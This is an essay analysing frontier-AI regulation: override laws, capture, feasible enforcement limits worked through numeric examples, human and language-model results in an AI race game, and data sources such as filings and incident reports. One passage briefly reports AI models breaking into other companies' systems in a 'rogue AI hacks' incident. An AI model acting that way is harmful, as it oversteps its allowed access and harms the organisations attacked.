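Whether an override is worth accepting depends on what would happen without it. Suppose the states can enforce only 0.22 in the running example, and a federal law that overrides them would enforce 0.4. The federal law saves the public $88 million compared with the states' current enforcement. But if the states would otherwise have reached 0.7, it costs the public $75 million. The override therefore leaves the public worse off on average if the states have more than a 54% chance of reaching 0.7. An override that expired after a few years would reduce the loss if the states would have reached that level.

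Critics on both sides suspect regulatory capture, in which a law or regulator serves the industry it is meant to control. David Sacks made that charge against Amodei's November plan, out of concern that strict rules would keep out competitors. The advocates have nearly the opposite complaint about the leaked bill. They fear that a weak rule would shield developers from a strong one. A company's support for a bill doesn't show whether either charge is true, so it is more useful to look at who would pay for the rule and which stricter rules it would prevent.

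Evaluators can be captured too. Lorica, a sceptic of new regulation, points out that before the financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many shaky securities got top grades. The leaked bill's ban on paying evaluators based on their results wouldn't fully prevent this, because a developer could still choose a more lenient evaluator next time. Lorica prefers independent standards like those used to test electrical products.

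Sceptics of regulation also argue more broadly that legislators are writing rules, often without clear definitions, for a technology that changes faster than they can amend a law. Koonin warns that documentation duties can turn into "compliance theater", which costs honest firms money and gives the public false comfort. Lorica would mostly apply existing law to particular uses of AI, but he also supports requiring secure training environments and reports of serious incidents inside companies. His support suggests that such rules could attract votes well beyond the safety movement.

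The public seems to favour stronger rules. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a Pew survey from February 2026 in which 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. In a YouGov poll the previous October, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would "destroy humanity" someday. Koonin argues that public resistance is mostly about how companies use AI, not about whether the United States should lead its development. The Pew result counts somewhat against him because the question was about speed, but the question didn't cover what people would give up for a slower pace. A strict rule would burden a few developers immediately, while its benefit would be spread thinly over everyone, so those developers have more reason to lobby than any single voter has to write to a senator.

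### The impossible and the merely unlikely

In *Political Feasibility* (2012), the philosophers Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith distinguish hard constraints from soft ones. Hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and nature, rule an outcome out. Soft constraints, which include economic, institutional and cultural conditions, make an outcome less likely, so feasibility under them is a matter of degree. People can change soft constraints over time.

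Koonin calls his three problems "hard constraints", but by this definition they are mostly soft. Better monitoring could make verification easier, a frightening incident could change what governments see as their interest, and voters could change their minds about how harmful delay is. A hard constraint would be something like the theorem that no menu of licences can separate the coin-tossing provider from an honest one when their test results have the same distribution. Political will cannot make those test results sufficient, although a regulator can collect different evidence.

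The ceiling of 0.7 in the running example is soft too. It follows from a market worth $125 million, and it changes when the market grows or another country joins. But a soft constraint can still be decisive. If no second country will join within five years, a developer that faces a standard of 0.8 this year will leave, just as it would if no other country could ever join.

Some people object that calling a rule infeasible helps make it infeasible. In the essay's example, a country should stop if it is at least 44% sure that its rival has stopped. Suppose both governments are 50% sure, and experts then persuade them that treaties never work. If their confidence falls to 40%, both will build, and the experts will appear to have been right. Abraham and colleagues likewise find, in all their versions of the game, that a country wants to accelerate if it expects its rival to accelerate. The objection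 has much less force where each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, because optimism can't sustain an agreement there, and it has no force against a hard constraint.

The opposite mistake is to plan for institutions that don't exist. Suppose a government sets the standard at 0.8 because it expects partners to adopt the same rule, but they don't. The developer leaves, and the risk is 8% instead of the 3% the government could have achieved alone. Similarly, a law that relies on a thousand skilled inspectors does little good if the agency has 36.

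A government can guard against both mistakes by writing the condition into the law. It could set the standard at 0.7 now and raise it to 0.8 once countries whose markets are worth another $55 million to the developer adopt the same rule. The developer would have no reason to leave in the meantime, and the other countries would know what joining would achieve.

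## How to estimate an attainable frontier

A government that wants to set the strictest standard developers will obey has to estimate that standard before it writes the law. It has to consider all the constraints together, because a rule that satisfies one can still violate another.

### A procedure

1. Choose outcomes that somebody can measure, such as spending on safety or the number of incidents. Measures of capability can help, but each covers only part of what a model can do.
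2. List the parties and their options. A developer can comply, cheat or leave, and its rivals can match a slowdown or exploit it.
3. Write down the constraints. Besides the incentive and participation constraints, there is an evidence constraint, which is that a regulator can treat two developers differently only if it can see a difference between them. For tests of a model's outputs, *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* gives the exact condition.
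4. Work out what each party would do under each candidate rule, given what the others would do.
5. Discard any rule that a developer would break or escape, or that needs evidence the regulator can't get.
6. Keep the Pareto-optimal outcomes of the remaining rules, which form the attainable frontier.
7. Change the uncertain inputs, both singly and together, and repeat steps 4 to 6.

### The procedure on the running example

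The developer in the running example bears $2 billion of an $8 billion catastrophe and chooses a safety effort of 0.2 if left alone. Suppose the fine is $450 million, the regulator catches 20% of violations, and leaving would cost the developer $300 million in lost profit. The two outcomes to measure are the chance of a catastrophe and spending on safety. The developer picks whichever of its three options costs it least:

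| Rule | Cost of complying ($ million) | Expected cost of cheating ($ million) | Developer's choice | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of 0.5 | 45 | 90 | Comply | 5% |
| Standard of 0.6 | 80 | 90 | Comply | 4% |
| Standard of 0.8 | 180 | 90 | Cheat | 8% |
| Standard of 0.8, checked only through documents that any developer could write | 180 | 0 | Cheat | 8% |
| Standard of 1, with the fine raised to $2 billion | 320 | 400 | Leave | 8% |

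Only the standards of 0.5 and 0.6 remain. Filling in the levels between and around them gives an attainable frontier that starts at $20 million of spending and an 8% risk, which is where the developer would be without a rule. It ends at $195 million and 3.8%, where the standard reaches 0.62 and the developer starts to gain from cheating. The technical frontier continues to zero risk at $500 million.

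### Which input is worth measuring

The limit of 0.62 depends on the developer's stake and the detection rate, and nobody has measured either for a real developer. The enforcement formula gives these limits for a range of values:

| Developer's stake | 10% detection | 20% detection | 40% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| $2 billion | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| $3 billion | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.90 |

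The limit lies between 0.52 and 0.72 if only the stake is uncertain, and between 0.5 and 0.8 if only detection is. If both are uncertain, it lies between 0.4 and 0.9, which means a remaining risk of 6% to 1%. Varying one input at a time, as Gan does in the checks on the race model, can therefore make an estimate look more certain than it is.

Measuring the detection rate is worth more than measuring the stake. If all nine combinations are equally likely and the regulator must choose one standard for them all, its best choice is 0.5, which fails only if the stake is $1 billion and detection is 10%. The expected total cost to everyone is then $547 million. If the regulator knew the detection rate, it could set the standard at 0.4, 0.52 or 0.7 accordingly, and the expected cost would fall to $521 million. Knowing the stake instead would reduce it to $528 million. The regulator should therefore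 be willing to pay up to $26 million per developer to learn the detection rate, but only $19 million to learn the stake.

The formula is about equally sensitive to both inputs, since a 10% error in either moves the limit by about 0.02. The detection rate matters more because it is more uncertain, with a highest value four times its lowest, compared with three times for the stake. If the stake could be anywhere from $0.5 billion to $5 billion, the limit would range from 0.47 to 0.92 at 20% detection, and the stake would matter more. A regulator can also raise the detection rate by hiring better inspectors, and measuring the rate helps show whether that worked.

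The estimate also depends on the assumed shape of the cost curve. Suppose effort costs $500 million × s³ instead of s². No effort still costs nothing and full effort still costs $500 million, but every level in between costs less. With a $2 billion stake and 20% detection, the limit rises from 0.62 to 0.72, the same increase as adding $1 billion to the stake would produce. Published models call for the same caution, and *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* lists its specific formulas among its limitations.

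### Do people behave as the models assume?

All these calculations assume that a developer works out its best response and follows it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) compared this kind of prediction with the choices of 338 of the 471 people recruited online.

Each participant played a company racing against one rival. In every round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. An Unsafe player also earned more in that round. Against a Safe rival, an Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and a Safe player earned 1; against an Unsafe rival, they earned 2 and 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

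Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, but only the winner risked a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each on average. Two who always chose Unsafe would each earn 61 in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. To predict behaviour, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) considers four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and copying the rival's last move after starting with either Safe or Unsafe. It also uses a model in which players imitate whoever does better. The predicted rates below come from that model's main setting.

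| Maximum risk | Equilibrium strategy | Predicted Unsafe choices | Participants' Unsafe choices after round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Always Unsafe, or start Unsafe and copy | 99.2% | 64% |
| 60% | Always Unsafe, or start Unsafe and copy | 98.0% | 56% |
| 90% | Start Safe and copy | 1.9% | 56% |

Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% should have ended nearly all Unsafe play, but it made no detectable difference. People chose Unsafe more often in the 10% group. But the researchers ran that group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the others, so something other than risk may explain part of the gap. The imitation model fit the data best when Fernández Domingos and Han assumed that players responded only weakly to differences in payoff.

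People responded much more clearly to their rivals. After a rival had chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round were about 2.4 times as high. This fits the race models, in which one developer's haste increases what the others stand to lose by being cautious.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players chose Safe, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant without each player's opening move (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe choice, the pattern tends to reverse. The researchers also looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing.

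If developers responded to penalties as weakly as these players did, some would cheat on a standard below the limit of 0.62, and some would obey one above it. But a company with lawyers and billions of dollars at stake probably calculates more carefully than a volunteer playing for a few pounds. The game also had no regulator and no outsiders to harm. Coming second protected a player from the setback, whereas a real catastrophe could hit every developer. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much more safely people would have played without one.

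Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger limits, and that some of them cited competitors as a reason. This is some evidence that real firms tend to follow their rivals, as the players did, although the companies may also have responded to the same political and commercial pressures.

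### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues, including both researchers from the human experiment, had language models play the same game. They compared 60 sets of choices from each of seven models with those of 340 people. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

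People also differed from one another far more than copies of the same model did. The researchers grouped similar sequences of moves into eleven patterns. All eleven occurred among the people, while every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fell into two. After the opening round, Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, so its play changed with the risk more sharply than people's did and was closer to the theory in this respect. GPT-5-nano mostly played Safe at every level of risk.

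These choices don't show that a model understood the game. In a separate check, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17%. Telling a model to act as a very risk-tolerant executive instead of a very cautious one raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, attitudes to risk measured before the game barely predicted how they played.

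If an analyst used language models as stand-ins for executives, the answer would therefore depend heavily on the model and the prompt. The results might matter more directly if companies let AI agents make commercial decisions, but a company would choose its own instructions and could override the agent. Neither experiment can supply a real developer's stake or detection rate.

### Real data for the inputs

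The size of the fine is the easiest input to find, because the law states it. For the EU's percentage fine, an analyst also needs the developer's revenue, which a company must disclose before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. At that rate, annual revenue would be about $67 billion and the maximum EU fine about $2 billion.

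Filings also contain evidence about competition between developers. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI faster, and that it won't slow down alone. He also thinks the company plays down how much it would sacrifice for safety. Because a prospectus has to attract investors, it is better evidence of what investors want to hear than of what the company would sacrifice.

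Safety spending is harder to find. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports a total for computing power, which doesn't show how much goes to safety work. Outsiders therefore use proxies. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, used a rough estimate of staffing and concluded that investment in safety roles looked negligible compared with spending on capability. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* counts the safety share of companies' publications but describes it as a doubtful proxy. A developer can publish a lot of safety research and still rush its tests. Disclosure is also shrinking in some areas. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), frontier developers have stopped reporting the size of their models.

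The *AI Safety Index* grades companies using 37 indicators and a panel of seven experts. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic 2.66 out of 4.3, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. Five of the nine companies answered its survey. The grades are useful for comparing companies, but nobody can convert a 2.66 into a safety effort of 0.6 or a number of dollars. The Future of Life Institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the gap between two companies is larger than the disagreement among the experts.

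A regulator could estimate the detection rate by sending two teams to inspect the same developers independently and comparing the violations they find. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by counting how many animals from a first catch reappear in a second. Suppose one team finds 12 violations, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The first team found 6 of the other's 10, which suggests that it catches about 60% of violations and that there are about 20 in all. If both teams overlook the same well-hidden violations, the true rate is lower. The analyst must then multiply the detection rate by the chance of winning in court, for which there is no record yet under AI law.

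Incident reports will soon provide some data. California's first summary of critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's emergency services office (Cal OES, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). The summary won't name companies, so outside analysts can't match incidents to the safety effort of particular developers. The reports themselves go to the governor and legislators, possibly with redactions (CalMatters, 2025).

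The count will also depend on how the law defines an incident. California's law did not cover the Hugging Face breach, an omission that State Senator Scott Wiener considers a mistake (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). A summary could therefore list no incidents for a year in which models broke into other companies' systems.

The developer's share price might show how much it stands to lose from an incident. If an incident cut the company's value by $3 billion, that would be a rough estimate of what investors expected it to cost the company. But part of the fall might reflect fear of new regulation, and the loss from a data breach is a poor guide to the loss from a catastrophe a thousand times as large.

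### Borrowing from other industries

With so little data on AI, an analyst might borrow detection rates from banking, aviation or pollution control. Those rates depend on what inspectors look for. An inspector can measure the smoke from a chimney against a fixed limit, whereas an AI inspector has to judge whether a test of dangerous abilities was thorough enough. Factory inspection records may help predict whether developers will file documents on time, but they are probably a poor guide to whether inspectors would notice a concealed test result. Bank supervision is likely to be a closer comparison, because bank examiners also judge internal controls and mathematical models.

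Older industries also have many more firms, so a regulator can average over thousands of factories, while frontier AI has only five to ten developers. If inspectors found one violator among six developers, the violation rate among such firms could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to 64% (a 95% confidence interval). AI also changes quickly, so a detection rate measured on this year's models may not apply to next year's. And an industry's records often depend on which sites its inspectors chose. If they visit only suspicious factories, they will find violations more often than they would at ordinary ones.

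### When a ranking is safer than a number

An analyst should publish the full range of estimates for a limit, never the middle value alone. Reasonable inputs can give anything from 0.4 to 0.9, so a single figure such as 0.62 implies more precision than the arithmetic supports.

The usual reply is that a government mostly needs to know which of two rules is better, and a ranking can be right even if the estimates behind it are wrong. A $450 million fine enforces a higher standard than California's $1 million fine in all nine combinations of stake and detection. The gap ranges from 0.29 to 0.57, so no plausible error in the stake or detection values would reverse the ranking.

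That reply fails when the ranking of the options changes within the uncertain range. With the $450 million fine, a standard of 0.5 does better than 0.8 in six of the nine combinations. In one, they do equally badly because the developer breaks both. But 0.8 does better in the remaining two, where detection is 40% and the stake is at least $2 billion.

The ranking of two rules is also fragile when they depend on different unknowns. Liability that raised the developer's stake to $5 billion would bring its effort to 0.5 without any inspectors. The $450 million fine, with the stake still at $2 billion, would produce more effort than that if detection is above 10% and less if it is below.

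Even the choice between punishing developers and leaving them alone can depend on uncertain inputs. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) modelled a race in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, in which developers that skip precautions move faster but may lose everything. When the prize is large and the race short, sanctions are useful only if that risk is high enough that developers would be better off if all were careful, but low enough that they skip precautions anyway. This range is 33% to 78% if unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, and 50% to 83% if it is twice as fast.

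At a risk of 40%, sanctions can make the developers jointly better off in the slower case but hold back worthwhile progress in the faster one. Han and colleagues find that rewards for careful developers avoid this over-regulation. Their calculation includes only the developers' own gains and losses, so counting harm to outsiders would widen the range in which sanctions are worthwhile.

When a ranking can flip, the most useful result is the value at which it flips. In the example, officials who don't know whether their detection rate is 15% or 30% may still be confident that it is above 10%, which is enough to choose the fine over liability.
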